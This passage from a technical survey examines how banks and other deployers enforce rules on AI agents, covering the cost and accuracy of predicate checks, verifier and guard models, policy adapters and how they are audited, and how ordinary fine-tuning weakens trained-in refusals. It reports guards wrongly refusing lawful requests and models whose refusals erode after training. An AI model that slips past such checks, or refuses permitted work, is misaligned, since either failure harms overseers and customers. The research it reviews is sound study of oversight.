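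Figures like these mostly measure the time to compare values the program already has. The bank's refund rule also needs the running total for the purchase and the approval record, and fetching those from another server could easily take longer than evaluating the rule. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) estimates that checks made by ToolGuard, a system that turns a written policy into Python code, added 7 to 10 database reads to each airline task that required a change to a booking.

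Rules about a whole sequence of actions take more computation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, describe a system that enforces rules such as "validate this file before another tool uses it". It converts the agent's history into a list of facts and uses a logic solver to determine whether the next action would break the rule. The stages took the following times on average for 152 recorded runs:

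| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Convert the history into facts | 0.06 s |
| Translate the written policy into logic, using Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.05 s |
| Check the rules with the solver | 0.27 s |
| Total | 4.38 s |

The one step that calls a language model takes more than 90% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest storing the translated policy so that later runs need only the conversion and the solver. The 0.27 seconds can still add up, because the system must recheck the history before each action it might block. An agent that attempts 20 such actions could wait up to about five seconds in total.

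VIGIL caught 69 of the 72 runs that broke a rule. AgentSpec, which is much faster, caught only 34 because many violations depended on what had happened several steps earlier. VIGIL also raised false alarms on 8 of the 80 harmless runs, in some cases because the translation had dropped a qualification from the written policy.

### Checks that call another model

PolicyGuard, which Kang and colleagues built, uses a language model as the check. Before the agent changes anything in the database, a verifier model receives the policy, a checklist and the conversation. It checks whether each requirement has been met, then either allows the change or blocks it and returns a message listing what is missing. Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuard on the airline tasks of tau2-bench, with the same model as both agent and verifier.

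| Agent and verifier | Average task without check | Average task with check | Typical delay for an allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.4 s | 45.3 s | 7.9 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.7 s | 57.7 s | 11.3 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.5 s | 112.3 s | 19.2 s |

The check added 13 to 45 seconds per task, or 40 to 66%, including the extra conversation after a block. All three companies have since released newer models, so the percentages are probably a better guide than the seconds.

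A single PolicyGuard check takes thousands of times as long as an AgentSpec predicate because the verifier processes the conversation and then writes out its reasoning token by token. A smaller verifier reduces the delay. When GPT-5.4 mini checked GPT-5.4, the check typically delayed an allowed change by 2.6 seconds, and the average task took 32.8 seconds, almost the same as without a check. However, the smaller verifier improved reliability less than the full one. The agent completed 46% of tasks on all four attempts without a check, 52% with the small verifier and 58% with the full one.

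### Whether a model call is worth the wait

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for enforcing regulations on agents, argues against this kind of check. He writes the delay of one agent step as

ℓ_step = ℓ_model + ℓ_before + ℓ_tool + ℓ_during + ℓ_after

where ℓ_model and ℓ_tool are the times for the model and the tool, and the other three terms are for checks before, during and after the action. His design rule is that a check should take no longer than a tool call, and never as long as a model call. He calls a check that needs another language model "structurally suspect" for two reasons: it doubles the delay of each step, and it is unpredictable in the same way as the model it is supposed to control. Where a rule does require an understanding of language, he recommends training a small deterministic classifier in advance.

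The PolicyGuard results only partly support the first objection. A model call before every step might well double the delay, but PolicyGuard checks only database changes, and there were fewer than two per task.

The second objection is harder to answer. In one conversation, the verifier accepted the agent's claim that a gift card held $200 and could cover a $192 fare difference, but the booking system then rejected the payment because the balance was too low. Code that read the card's balance would have avoided this mistake. In another conversation, the verifier rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" because the customer had not replied with the single word "yes".

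Kang and colleagues argue that many rules nonetheless depend on more than the proposed action. By their count, 29 of the 43 requirements in the airline policy depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results. They also calculate what a check loses without that history. Let p(H, A) be the probability that action A is allowed after history H. A check that receives only A has to give the same verdict whatever the history, and its lowest possible mean squared error is higher than that of a check with the full history by

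E[Var(p(H, A) | A)]

Suppose half of a set of identical booking requests follow a clear confirmation from the customer and the other half do not. Then p is 1 or 0 with equal probability, its variance is 0.25, and a check that receives only the request can be right no more than half the time on average.

In a version without the checklist, the agent failed all 104 attempts at tasks that required a change when the researchers removed the dialogue from the verifier's input. With the dialogue, it completed 26%.

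This argument shows that a check needs the history, but code can store that too. The bank needs a model only to interpret the customer's words, and it can often design the system so that no interpretation is needed. If customers confirm a payment by pressing a button, the confirmation is a database record that a predicate can look up. The advice rule has no such shortcut, because the bank wants to control the words themselves. Besanson's suggestion of a small trained classifier suits that rule well, provided the bank measures the classifier's errors as carefully as it would a larger model's.

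### Delays that overlap with writing

Some checks can run while the model is working. A guard that takes 150 ms to classify the request adds no delay if it starts at the same time as a model that needs 200 ms to produce its first token. The server holds back the first token until the guard has finished. If the guard blocks the request, the server has wasted a little computation.

Hidden-state probes and exchange classifiers also run while the model writes, so the customer may notice no delay, but a classifier still takes computing power. Anthropic reported that its first Constitutional Classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Cunningham and colleagues found that their two-stage successor needed about one-fortieth of the computation of an exchange classifier that examined everything.

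A check on the finished answer can't run while the model is still writing. Neither can a check on a proposed action, such as a bank transfer, because the result is needed before the action is carried out.

### A budget for one answer

Suppose the bank's model takes 200 ms to produce its first token and then writes 300 more at 20 ms each. With a merged adapter, the answer takes

0.2 + 300 × 0.02 = 6.2 seconds

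A separate adapter increases this to 0.26 + 300 × 0.026 = 8.1 seconds at the lower end of the range that Gowda and colleagues measured, and to 0.5 + 300 × 0.032 = 10.1 seconds at the upper end. The lower figure is more likely here, since a model that needs 20 ms per token is probably larger than the ones they tested.

The next table adds one item at a time to the 6.2 seconds. The rows for the advice guard are estimates. An ordinary adapter must reprocess the conversation before it can produce a verdict, while a late-activated one takes roughly as long as one more token. The other checks apply when the assistant proposes an action, and the table uses the same model writing time for them to allow comparison.

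| Addition to the merged model | Extra delay | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Separate adapter instead of a merged one | 1.9–3.9 s | 8.1–10.1 s |
| Advice guard, ordinary adapter | about 0.3–0.5 s | 6.5–6.7 s |
| Advice guard, late-activated adapter | about 0.03 s | 6.2 s |
| AgentWall decision or AgentSpec predicate | 0.0002–0.003 s | 6.2 s |
| VIGIL, solver check only | 0.27 s | 6.5 s |
| VIGIL, including translation of the policy | 4.38 s | 10.6 s |
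| PolicyGuard, small verifier | 2.6 s | 8.8 s |
| PolicyGuard, full verifier | 7.9–19.2 s | 14.1–25.4 s |

Guarding the finished answer delays the first word the customer sees, which the totals don't show. Without the guard, the first word appears after 0.2 seconds. If the bank holds the answer until the guard approves it, the first word appears after more than 6 seconds, even when the guard takes only 30 ms. For a chat assistant, this could be the most noticeable delay in the table, and it is a good reason to prefer a check that works while the model writes.

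### Training, false blocks and people

Training takes place before deployment, so customers don't wait for it. Scale AI's profiling training cost about $186. PolicyGuard with GPT-5.4 added about 1.1 cents to each conversation, so $186 would pay to verify roughly 16,500 conversations. A bank that handles 200,000 conversations a day would spend about $2,200 a day on verification. The comparison leaves out the cost of staff who write and label the training examples, and the bank has to pay for training again whenever it retrains the adapter.

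Recovering from a false block can take longer than the check that caused it. Kang and colleagues counted the messages from agents and customers in tasks where a change was due. ToolGuard's Python checks added 4 to 6 messages per task, compared with 2 to 4 for PolicyGuard, whose explanations helped the agent correct its request. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, ToolGuard blocked so many legitimate changes that the share of tasks completed on all four attempts fell from 72% to 58%.

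A customer blocked by the bank's guard may need help from staff. If the guard wrongly blocks 1% of 200,000 legitimate requests a day and staff take five minutes to resolve each one, the bank needs about 167 hours of staff time every day. Reducing the false-block rate by a tenth would save almost 17 of those hours, which may well justify using a slightly slower guard.

Refunds above $500 wait for a manager by design. Besanson models this wait as a queue. If requests arrive at random at a rate of λ per hour, and each of c managers can handle μ per hour, the average wait is

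W = P_wait / (cμ − λ)

where P_wait is the probability that all the managers are busy when a request arrives. Suppose two managers each need five minutes per request on average, so that together they can handle 24 an hour. With 18 requests an hour, the average wait is about 6 minutes. With 22 an hour, it is about 26 minutes. The bank therefore can't choose its refund limit without considering how many managers are available. Besanson also recommends setting a time limit and denying the request if nobody has answered by then, since approving it automatically would switch the rule off whenever the managers were busy.

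## Changing, combining, withdrawing and auditing rules

Suppose the bank requires a manager's approval for refunds above $500, and it lowers that limit to $300. The amount of work depends on where the bank enforces the limit.

| Place for the rule | What the bank changes | What it has to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | One number | Amounts on both sides of $300, on every route that can move money |
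| Policy prompt | One line of text | Violation rate and over-refusal, on a fresh sample |
| Separate adapter | The training examples, then the file the server loads | Violation rate, over-refusal and general abilities |
| Merged adapter | The training examples, then the model's weights | The same, on the merged model that customers will use |

### Lowering the refund limit

Editing the predicate takes a minute, but the bank still has to check a few things. A customer who received $400 last week without approval, when the limit was $500, may now ask for another $20 on the same purchase. The new predicate requires a manager's approval for that $20, and the bank has to decide whether it wants this. The explanation the assistant receives when a refund is blocked may still mention $500. More refunds will also go to managers, and in the earlier queue example, a rise from 18 to 22 requests an hour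 increased the average wait from 6 to 26 minutes.

Editing the prompt is just as quick, but the bank can't verify the result with a few boundary cases. The model might stay within the $300 limit in one conversation and exceed it in the next, so the bank has to estimate the violation rate again.

If the bank lowers the limit for refunds without approval from $500 to $300, an adapter needs new training, with examples that teach it that refunds between $300 and $500 now need approval. It is safer to train a new adapter from the original model than to continue from the old one, which has learned the $500 limit. The computing cost may be small, as it was for Scale AI's $186 profiling run, but the bank also has to relabel examples and find fresh test cases each time.

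Small updates can also go badly wrong. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) used a small set of corrected mistakes to update the model behind a food-delivery company's customer-service agent, which handles refunds among other tasks. They tried three methods. Supervised fine-tuning collapsed during training. Preference optimisation produced a model that immediately handed customers over to a person and passed only 15.1% of simulated cases. In the third method, the model acted as its own teacher and received the correction only in that role. The updated model passed 94.1%. A bank that retrains on a few dozen new refund examples should therefore rerun its whole test, including the parts unrelated to refunds.

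Once the new adapter passes, a bank that keeps adapters separate loads the new file and keeps the old one in case of problems. A bank that merges adapters has to replace the model's weights. It can withdraw a merged rule by subtracting the adapter, if it has kept the adapter's two matrices. But if the bank has trained the model further since the merge, the changes from that training stay in the weights, although they were fitted to the merged model. Keeping a copy of the original weights is simpler. A company that received only the merged model can neither subtract the adapter nor restore the original weights.

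### Requests that a change breaks

An aggregate result can hide the damage a change does. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested guards on requests in which the action stayed the same and only the evidence of permission varied. For example, a refund might be lawful under an active delegation but forbidden after someone revokes that delegation. The researchers then kept the policy and evidence the same but changed the guard's required answer from a single decision to a structured report in a fixed format.

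In five of six runs, the guard approved some lawful requests it had previously rejected and rejected others it had previously approved. The net change over 80 lawful requests ranged from 3 fewer approvals to 27 more. In another run, the guard newly approved 13 lawful requests and newly rejected 2, one of them a delegated refund. A bank that checked only the total would have seen 11 more approvals and missed the 2 new rejections.

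Jing and colleagues recommend accepting a new version of a guard only if it blocks the designated forbidden actions, returns a usable decision every time, and still allows every request on a list fixed in advance. For the new refund limit, that list might include a $300 refund without approval and a $450 refund with it. The versions have to be compared request by request, so that a gain elsewhere can't make up for a loss on the list.

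### When the prompt and the weights disagree

A bank in a hurry might leave the old adapter in place and state the new limit in the prompt. *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (2025) tests this situation with a 7B model trained on policies about which tools to call, then given a changed version of the policy in its prompt. The scores below combine the choice of tool with the details of the call.

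| Model | Original policy | Changed policy, in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, policy always in the prompt | 21.5% | 19.4% |
| Adapter trained on worked reasoning | 54.5% | 38.7% |
| Three training stages, two of them on all weights | 81.1% | 63.0% |

The trained models scored 16 to 18 points lower on the changed policy than on the original, while the untrained model lost only 2. Part of what the trained models had learned was evidently tied to the old rules. They still did much better than the untrained model because they had also learned the task. However, on an artificial policy with many nested conditions, an adapter trained only on final answers scored 5.4% after the change, below the untrained model's 13.2%.

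Jiang and colleagues avoid the conflict by keeping business rules in the model's input. They train the model on mistakes from several versions of the rules, judging each mistake by the version in force at the time, so that the model learns to follow whichever rules appear in its input. Before each release, they rebuild the simulated test from the latest rules and require the new model to do at least as well overall as the deployed one. They then run a comparison on live traffic and get a person's approval. Over five rounds, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, which the company had been using. But each round also corrected many other mistakes, so these figures don't show how much the mixture of rule versions contributed.

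The bank could also train several versions of the rule into one model and give each a label. Liu and colleagues assign every policy an identifier, and a separate routing system chooses which identifier to put in the prompt. The bank could then switch between versions it had already trained, but a new limit, such as $250, would still require training.

### Why optional rules multiply

So far the bank has had one set of rules for everyone. A company that serves several countries, age groups or business clients may need to switch rules on and off for each. With n optional rules, each either on or off, there are

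2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2ⁿ

possible subsets. Ten rules give 1,024, including the subset with every rule off. If the company trains a model or adapter for each subset alone, at $186 apiece, it pays about $190,000. Testing each on 3,000 cases takes more than three million cases, and changing one rule means retraining the 512 versions that include it.

Predicates don't have this problem. The company writes ten of them, runs those that apply to the customer, and blocks the action if any of them fails. Guard models can work the same way, but their wrongful refusals add up. On formal access policies, Jing and colleagues found that a Qwen model with 27 billion weights approved 757 of 767 lawful requests and 1 of 448 forbidden ones. Adding OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard as a second reviewer removed the one wrong approval, but the pair approved only 586 of the lawful requests.

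A company could also train one adapter per rule and add up the ones it needs. That takes only ten adapters, but each would be trained separately, so nothing ensures that they work together. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) address this in *MOSAIC* with learned tokens. They train up to five vectors for each rule and keep the model's weights frozen. To apply several rules at once, the system places each rule's vectors before the user's message, as if they were words.

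The vectors have to work in combination, so Peng and colleagues train them on subsets of different sizes. To stop training from growing exponentially, they fix a total number of examples for each subset size and divide it among the subsets of that size. They tested five categories that might be unsuitable for minors, such as alcohol and betting, on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Forbidden requests refused: one rule on | Four rules on | Over-refusal: one rule on | Four rules on |
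|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | 76.7% | 44.5% | 10.2% | 13.9% |
| Low-rank adapter | 99.4% | 98.9% | 7.3% | 6.1% |
| Five learned tokens per rule | 99.8% | 100.0% | 4.3% | 1.8% |

The learned tokens matched the adapter at refusing forbidden requests and caused fewer unnecessary refusals. With rules in the prompt, the model refused fewer than half of the forbidden requests once four rules were active. The over-refusal test used requests from other categories and general questions, but no permitted requests that closely resemble forbidden ones, such as a question about cooking with wine. The results therefore show that the rules can be combined, but not that the model applies them precisely.

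### How Compliance2LoRA generates an adapter

*Compliance2LoRA*, by Pankayaraj Pathmanathan and Furong Huang, replaces the 2ⁿ trained versions with one network that produces an adapter for any chosen subset. A network that outputs the weights of another network is called a hypernetwork. This one works in four steps:

1. A frozen embedding model turns the text of each safety policy into a vector.
2. Attention layers combine the vectors into one. A mask hides the policies that are switched off, so they contribute nothing.
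3. A small neural network converts the combined vector into the matrices A and B of a rank-32 adapter.
4. The system adds this adapter to a frozen reasoning model. Every layer of the model uses the same generated A and B for a given type of matrix.

Training adjusts only the attention layers and the network that generates the adapter. This network has to learn from the data what each policy contributes, so the reasoning model first answers every harmful prompt four times: with only the relevant policy in the prompt, with no policy, with all the policies, and with all except the relevant one. For a request to find someone's home address, the relevant policy is the one on privacy.

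Pathmanathan and Huang then remove the policies from the prompt and use the mask to indicate which were present. In the first stage, the model learns to reproduce each answer under the matching mask. In the second, it is trained on pairs of answers with direct preference optimisation. When the mask turns off only the privacy policy, the preferred answer is the one written without that policy; when the policy is on, the preference is reversed. The training set grows to four answers per prompt, however many subsets of policies there are.

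They tested the method on two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. The policies covered eight broad categories, including violence, privacy and misinformation. For the 7B model with all policies on, a guard model judged the following shares of answers to harmful prompts safe:

| Method | Safe answers | Average tokens | Models needed for n optional policies |
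|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.0% | not reported | – |
| Policies in the prompt | 93.6% | 2,082 | 1 |
| Separate training for each subset | 97.0% | 633 | 2ⁿ |
| Generated adapter | 97.6% | 577 | 1 |

On the 1.5B model, the generated adapter reached 90.1%, compared with 87.5% for the prompt and 84.5% for separate training. One network therefore did at least as well as separate training on this measure, although the 0.6-point difference on the larger model is too small to mean much. The paper reports no over-refusal rates, so some of the gain could come from refusing more requests overall.

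### What the token counts include

The prompt method uses more than three times as many tokens as the generated adapter, but this probably overstates the difference in running time. Pathmanathan and Huang report "inference tokens" without specifying whether these include the prompt. They probably do, because the prompt method uses about 1,450 more tokens than separate training, and the policy text and instructions in the paper's appendix are roughly that long. Most of the extra tokens would then be text that the model processes, which takes much less time per token than text it generates.

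Prompt caching would reduce this overhead further. If many prompts begin with the same text, the server can reuse the cached keys and values for it. The server processes the 1,450 tokens of policy on the first request, and only the text after them on later ones. If the whole gap is policy text, each later request would have about 630 new tokens, close to the number for the other two methods. The stored policy still takes up memory, and the model still has to attend to it for every token it generates.

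Caching depends on the order of the prompt, because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. The template in the appendix puts the user's request before the policies, so the policy text has different keys and values for each request. The server can't reuse them unless a developer moves the policies to the beginning. Optional rules also reduce the benefit of caching, since each subset of rules in use needs its own cached keys and values, except for any opening text it shares with other subsets.

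A generated adapter uses computing time and storage that the token count doesn't measure. The company can generate an adapter once for each subset it uses and store it, but every token takes longer if the company keeps the adapter separate from the weights.

### Rules that stay partly active

Switching a policy off in *Compliance2LoRA* weakens its effect but doesn't remove it. After the first training stage, the 7B model still gave safe answers to 90.9% of harmful prompts when the policy relevant to each prompt was masked, compared with 80.0% for the original model. The second stage may reduce this remaining effect, since it explicitly trains the model on the difference between a policy being on and off.

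Pathmanathan and Huang also counted how often the fully trained model's reasoning referred to each policy. Masking misinformation and privacy together, a combination absent from training, reduced references to misinformation from 266 to 61 and references to privacy from 172 to 81. Deleting the two policies from an ordinary prompt still left 85 and 86 references respectively, so some would have appeared anyway. Masking could also affect a policy that was still on. Masking privacy and sexual content raised references to misinformation from 266 to 359.

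In one example with those two policies masked, a user asked the model to arrange a meeting for sex. The model still refused, citing the policies on harassment and violence. Refusals that persist after a policy is masked are harmless for a company that wants extra caution, but they matter more to a bank that gains a licence to give investment advice and wants to remove its advice rule.

The experiments covered new combinations of known policies, but no new or reworded policies. A hypernetwork can accept the sentence "refunds above $300 need approval", which differs from the $500 version by one digit, but nobody has shown that it would produce an adapter with the right limit.

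### Guards that take the policy as input

Guard models that receive the policy with each request seem to make a rule about language easier to change, since the bank only has to edit the text. But the edit only works if the guard bases its verdict on that text.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested whether guard models stop enforcing a rule once it is deleted from their policy. They took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule, so a guard that followed the policy would call the conversation safe. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained to apply custom policies, did so in 36% of cases. A general-purpose Qwen model with 4 billion weights did so in 64%, and its reasoning version in 82%. A bank that deletes a rule from a guard's policy should therefore test whether the guard still enforces it. Changing the order of the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy, from 81.7% to 74.2%.

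Reasoning helped but is slow, so the paper's own guard, Latent Policy Guardrail, does most of its reasoning without words. At each reasoning step, the model's last hidden state goes through a small learned conversion and becomes the next input, replacing the token a model would normally choose and feed back in. The guard takes ten such steps, four on the user's intent and six on the relevant rules, then writes a short verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3". During training, a teacher writes out its full reasoning, and the guard learns to match the teacher's hidden states at the point where the verdict begins. Without this part of the training, accuracy fell by almost 20 points.

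The guard averaged 84.5% accuracy on two benchmarks that resembled its training data. It took 748 ms per verdict, about 11 times faster than the Qwen reasoning model at 8,383 ms. Its accuracy was 96.9% on one benchmark but only 72.2% on the other, which included shuffled policies and deleted rules. DynaGuard-8B scored 71.8% on that harder test. Ten hidden steps can therefore replace a long written argument with little loss of accuracy, but the guard still makes many mistakes when policies change.

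OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models write out their reasoning. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the models were given several policies at once. The larger model classified 46.3% of test inputs correctly under every policy, and the smaller one 43.6%, so accuracy on a single policy would be higher. OpenAI says the models can be too slow and expensive to check all of a platform's content. With a similar internal model, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select what to check, and sometimes runs the check in the background.

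How well these guards work depends heavily on how the policy is written. Jing and colleagues found that the smaller model was right on all 160 test cases with plain-language policies but on only 84.2% of requests under formal access policies, where it wrongly denied 174 of the 767 lawful requests. It refused one employee access to an expense claim she had submitted herself, because her permission had to be inferred from several rules.

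*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of complexity directly. A guard had to identify exactly which rules a conversation violated, at three levels of complexity. The first level had about 16 independent rules per policy, the second added exceptions and conditions, and the third rewrote everything in an invented vocabulary.

| Exact matches | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented vocabulary |
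|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |

The guard's score on the second level rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when it checked one rule at a time, with the related exceptions already grouped with that rule. This requires a separate call for every rule, which is practical for the bank because it has only one rule about language. The bank should put the exceptions next to the rule they modify.

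### Auditing a rule

An auditor can find the refund limit by reading the predicate. The bank's version history shows who changed the limit and when, and a log can record the amount and approval status behind each blocked refund. The auditor still has to check that every payment goes through the predicate.

A guard's policy is just as readable, but the guard's verdicts are harder to explain. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can contain invented content that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given. Latent Policy Guardrail outputs the rule it flags as broken. An auditor can compare that rule with the conversation, but can't read the model's ten hidden steps.

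An adapter stores the rule as a long list of unlabelled numbers, so the $300 figure can't be looked up in it. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) investigated what can be learned from those numbers without running the model. He made 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, including ordinary adapters, adapters trained to prefer harmful answers and adapters trained to prefer unhelpful ones. For each, he computed BA and measured its singular values and main directions. He then used a simple classifier to predict the type of adapter from these measurements.

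The classifier separated every pair of types perfectly. The most informative comparison is between the harmful and unhelpful adapters, because Paul trained both by preference optimisation with the same settings and changed only the data. However, that test included only five adapters. The separation of ordinary from harmful adapters is weaker evidence about content, because the ordinary ones came from supervised fine-tuning and the classifier could have detected the training method instead.

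Its complete failure on adapters made by another method makes that concern more serious. Paul built ten of the 38 adapters without ordinary training, by writing directions taken from the model's activations directly into the matrices. A classifier trained on the preference-optimised adapters rated all ten healthier than any preference-optimised adapter. The six he tested for behaviour produced only incoherent text, so it isn't clear whether working adapters made this way would also escape detection.

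The measurements were somewhat related to behaviour. Adapters trained to prefer harmful answers complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% for ordinary adapters, and compliance rose with longer training. Across 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the classifier's score and harmful compliance was 0.72, but this mostly reflected the difference between the two groups.

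Such a classifier can only sort adapters into types for which it has labelled examples. To distinguish a $300 adapter from a $500 one, the bank would have to train many of each, and even then it would learn nothing about an adapter made in a different way. It is more practical to keep each adapter's training examples, settings, exact base model version and test results, along with a cryptographic fingerprint of the file. The auditor can then use the fingerprint to confirm that the server is running the adapter the bank tested.

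## What ordinary further fine-tuning does to a trained-in rule

Suppose the bank has trained its advice rule into the assistant with an adapter, and the model has passed its tests. Six months later, another team fine-tunes the assistant on a few thousand good customer conversations so that it explains products more clearly. The advice rule may stop working, even though none of the new examples contains forbidden advice. The refund limit is unaffected because its check runs on the payment server.

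### How the two updates combine

Let D_rule be the change that the rule adapter makes to a weight matrix, and D_task the change from the later training. For an input x, the layer now computes

(W + D_rule + D_task)x = Wx + D_rule x + D_task x

Freezing W keeps only the first term constant. The model's answer depends on the whole sum, so the task update can cancel the rule's effect without changing W or D_rule.

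Suppose one direction in the layer's output controls refusal, and the model refuses when the output along that direction is at least 1. For a forbidden request, the original weights contribute 0 and the rule adapter contributes 2, so the model refuses. If the task update subtracts 1.5, the total falls to 0.5 and the model answers.

A smaller loss could go unnoticed. If the task update subtracts only 0.8, the total is 1.2 and the model still refuses. The bank's test shows no change, even though the margin above the threshold has shrunk from 1 to 0.2. Another round of similar training would bring the total down to 0.4, and the rule would fail.

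Harmless examples can push in this direction because they all show the assistant answering, often about money. Training on them makes an answer more likely for inputs with similar features, and a forbidden request for advice shares most of those features. The rule is safe if D_task x is close to zero for forbidden requests, which is plausible when the new data have little in common with them. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) analyses a similar case in a linear classifier, where the new examples are nearly perpendicular to one another and to the old ones. Under some further assumptions, a model that merges several adapters still classifies every task's examples correctly. The bank can't count on its data being this separate, since its new conversations and its forbidden requests are about the same funds.

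A real language model is also more complex than the toy case. It has dozens of layers with nonlinear steps between them, so the effects of two updates on the final answer don't simply add. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes an example in which merged adapters conflicted in the last layers and brought back traces of reasoning.

A developer can carry out the later training in several ways:

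- Merge the rule adapter, then train a new adapter on top. The rule is in place during training, and the developer can undo the damage by unloading the new adapter.
- Continue training the rule adapter itself. This overwrites the numbers that store the rule, so the developer needs a saved copy to get it back.
- Train the task adapter on the original model and add the two adapters afterwards. Neither adapter has ever run with the other. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) warns that merging a refusal adapter with a capability adapter can dilute the refusals, though this is a caution and not a measurement.

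Rounding during a merge can weaken trained behaviour before any further training begins. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), one training method had a weaker effect on both models after merging, probably because its changes to the weights were small and spread out.

### What happened to 138 fine-tuned models

The largest set of measurements comes from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight chat models on five ordinary data sets, which were Alpaca and Dolly (general instructions with answers), Code-Alpaca (programming instructions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MedQA (medical exam questions).

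For each combination of model and data set, the researchers trained a rank-16 adapter on the attention matrices for 200 steps, using 1,600 examples. They did this with three random seeds, which produced 120 models. They also trained all the weights of two models on the three instruction data sets, which produced another 18. Each model then received 288 harmful requests, and a language model judged whether it complied. A second judge from another model family agreed with the first on 98.7% of answers from the seven main chat models and their adapted versions, and on 93.3% of answers from the fully fine-tuned models.

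| Harmful requests answered | Before | Adapter, instruction data | Adapter, task data | All weights, instruction data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% | 53.5–84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% | 40.6–70.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% | – |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 9.7–23.6% | 1.7–5.9% | – |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 6.9–47.6% | 0.3–35.8% | – |
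| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 10.1–35.8% | 0.7–1.7% | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11.1–21.9% | 0.3–2.8% | – |

Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 models, made up of 66 of the 120 with adapters and all 18 with full fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B declined to explain how to rob a bank before training on Alpaca and began to list the steps afterward, although Alpaca contains no statement that robbing banks is acceptable.

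The type of data mattered most. Compliance rose by at least 10 points with all 24 adapters trained on Alpaca, 21 of the 24 trained on Dolly and 18 of the 24 trained on Code-Alpaca, but with only 3 of the 24 trained on GSM8K and none of those trained on MedQA. All three GSM8K cases involved OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points, so a developer can't assume a narrow task is harmless. The bank's customer conversations, with their varied questions and helpful answers, are probably closer to the instruction data than to the mathematics problems.

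Full fine-tuning weakened refusal of harmful requests more than adapter training did. Across the nine runs on instruction data, Llama complied with an average of 44% of harmful requests after adapter training and 76% after full fine-tuning. For Qwen3-8B, the averages were 27% and 52%.

Results also varied when only the random seed changed. Three runs of Qwen3-14B on Code-Alpaca ended with compliance rates of 10.1%, 13.2% and 35.8%. The typical spread between seeds was 5 points. A bank that retrains with the same data and settings therefore has to test the new model, even if the last one passed.

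Most of the damage came early. In the adapter runs that ended with a rise of at least 10 points, the median rise was 9 points after 25 steps, 18 after 50 and 22 at the end. Cao and colleagues took the intermediate measurements for only one seed per combination. Twenty-five steps used 200 examples, so even a small update isn't necessarily safe.

### Longer training and unreliable judges

The damage may not keep growing as training continues. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on four models for five passes through the data and tested them with 1,840 unsafe questions. When the training tasks were mathematics, science and reading, harmful answers generally became more common in the first one or two passes and then declined. By the end, the two models with 8 billion weights were about as safe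 as before training, and a Qwen model with 4 billion was safer. Only a Llama model with 1 billion weights ended up less safe on average.

These results come from tasks with a definite right answer, so they don't show that the harm from Alpaca or Dolly would also fade. But developers often choose the copy of the model that performs best on the new task, and here that was usually the last one. A safety test of an earlier copy could give the wrong impression of the model customers will use.

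Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that an automated judge can flag a fine-tuned model's meaningless answers as unsafe. After training on multiple-choice science questions, a Qwen model answered many unsafe questions with a single letter, and the judge, Llama Guard 3, classified many of these answers as unsafe. The bank should read a sample of the flagged answers before concluding that its rule has failed, though a model that gives meaningless answers also needs fixing.

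### Harmful requests remain distinguishable

Fine-tuning may have reduced refusals by erasing the difference between harmful and harmless requests from the model's activations, or by leaving that difference in place but weakening its link to refusal. To test which happened, Cao and colleagues trained hidden-state probes on each original model and applied them to its fine-tuned versions without adjusting them.

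They took readings at the last token of the request and again a few formatting tokens later, just before the model starts its answer.

Probes applied at the end of the request could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in all 138 models, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The separation between the two groups is the difference between their average scores divided by the spread of the scores. In the fine-tuned models, it was 97 to 113% of its original value, including in a Ministral version that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

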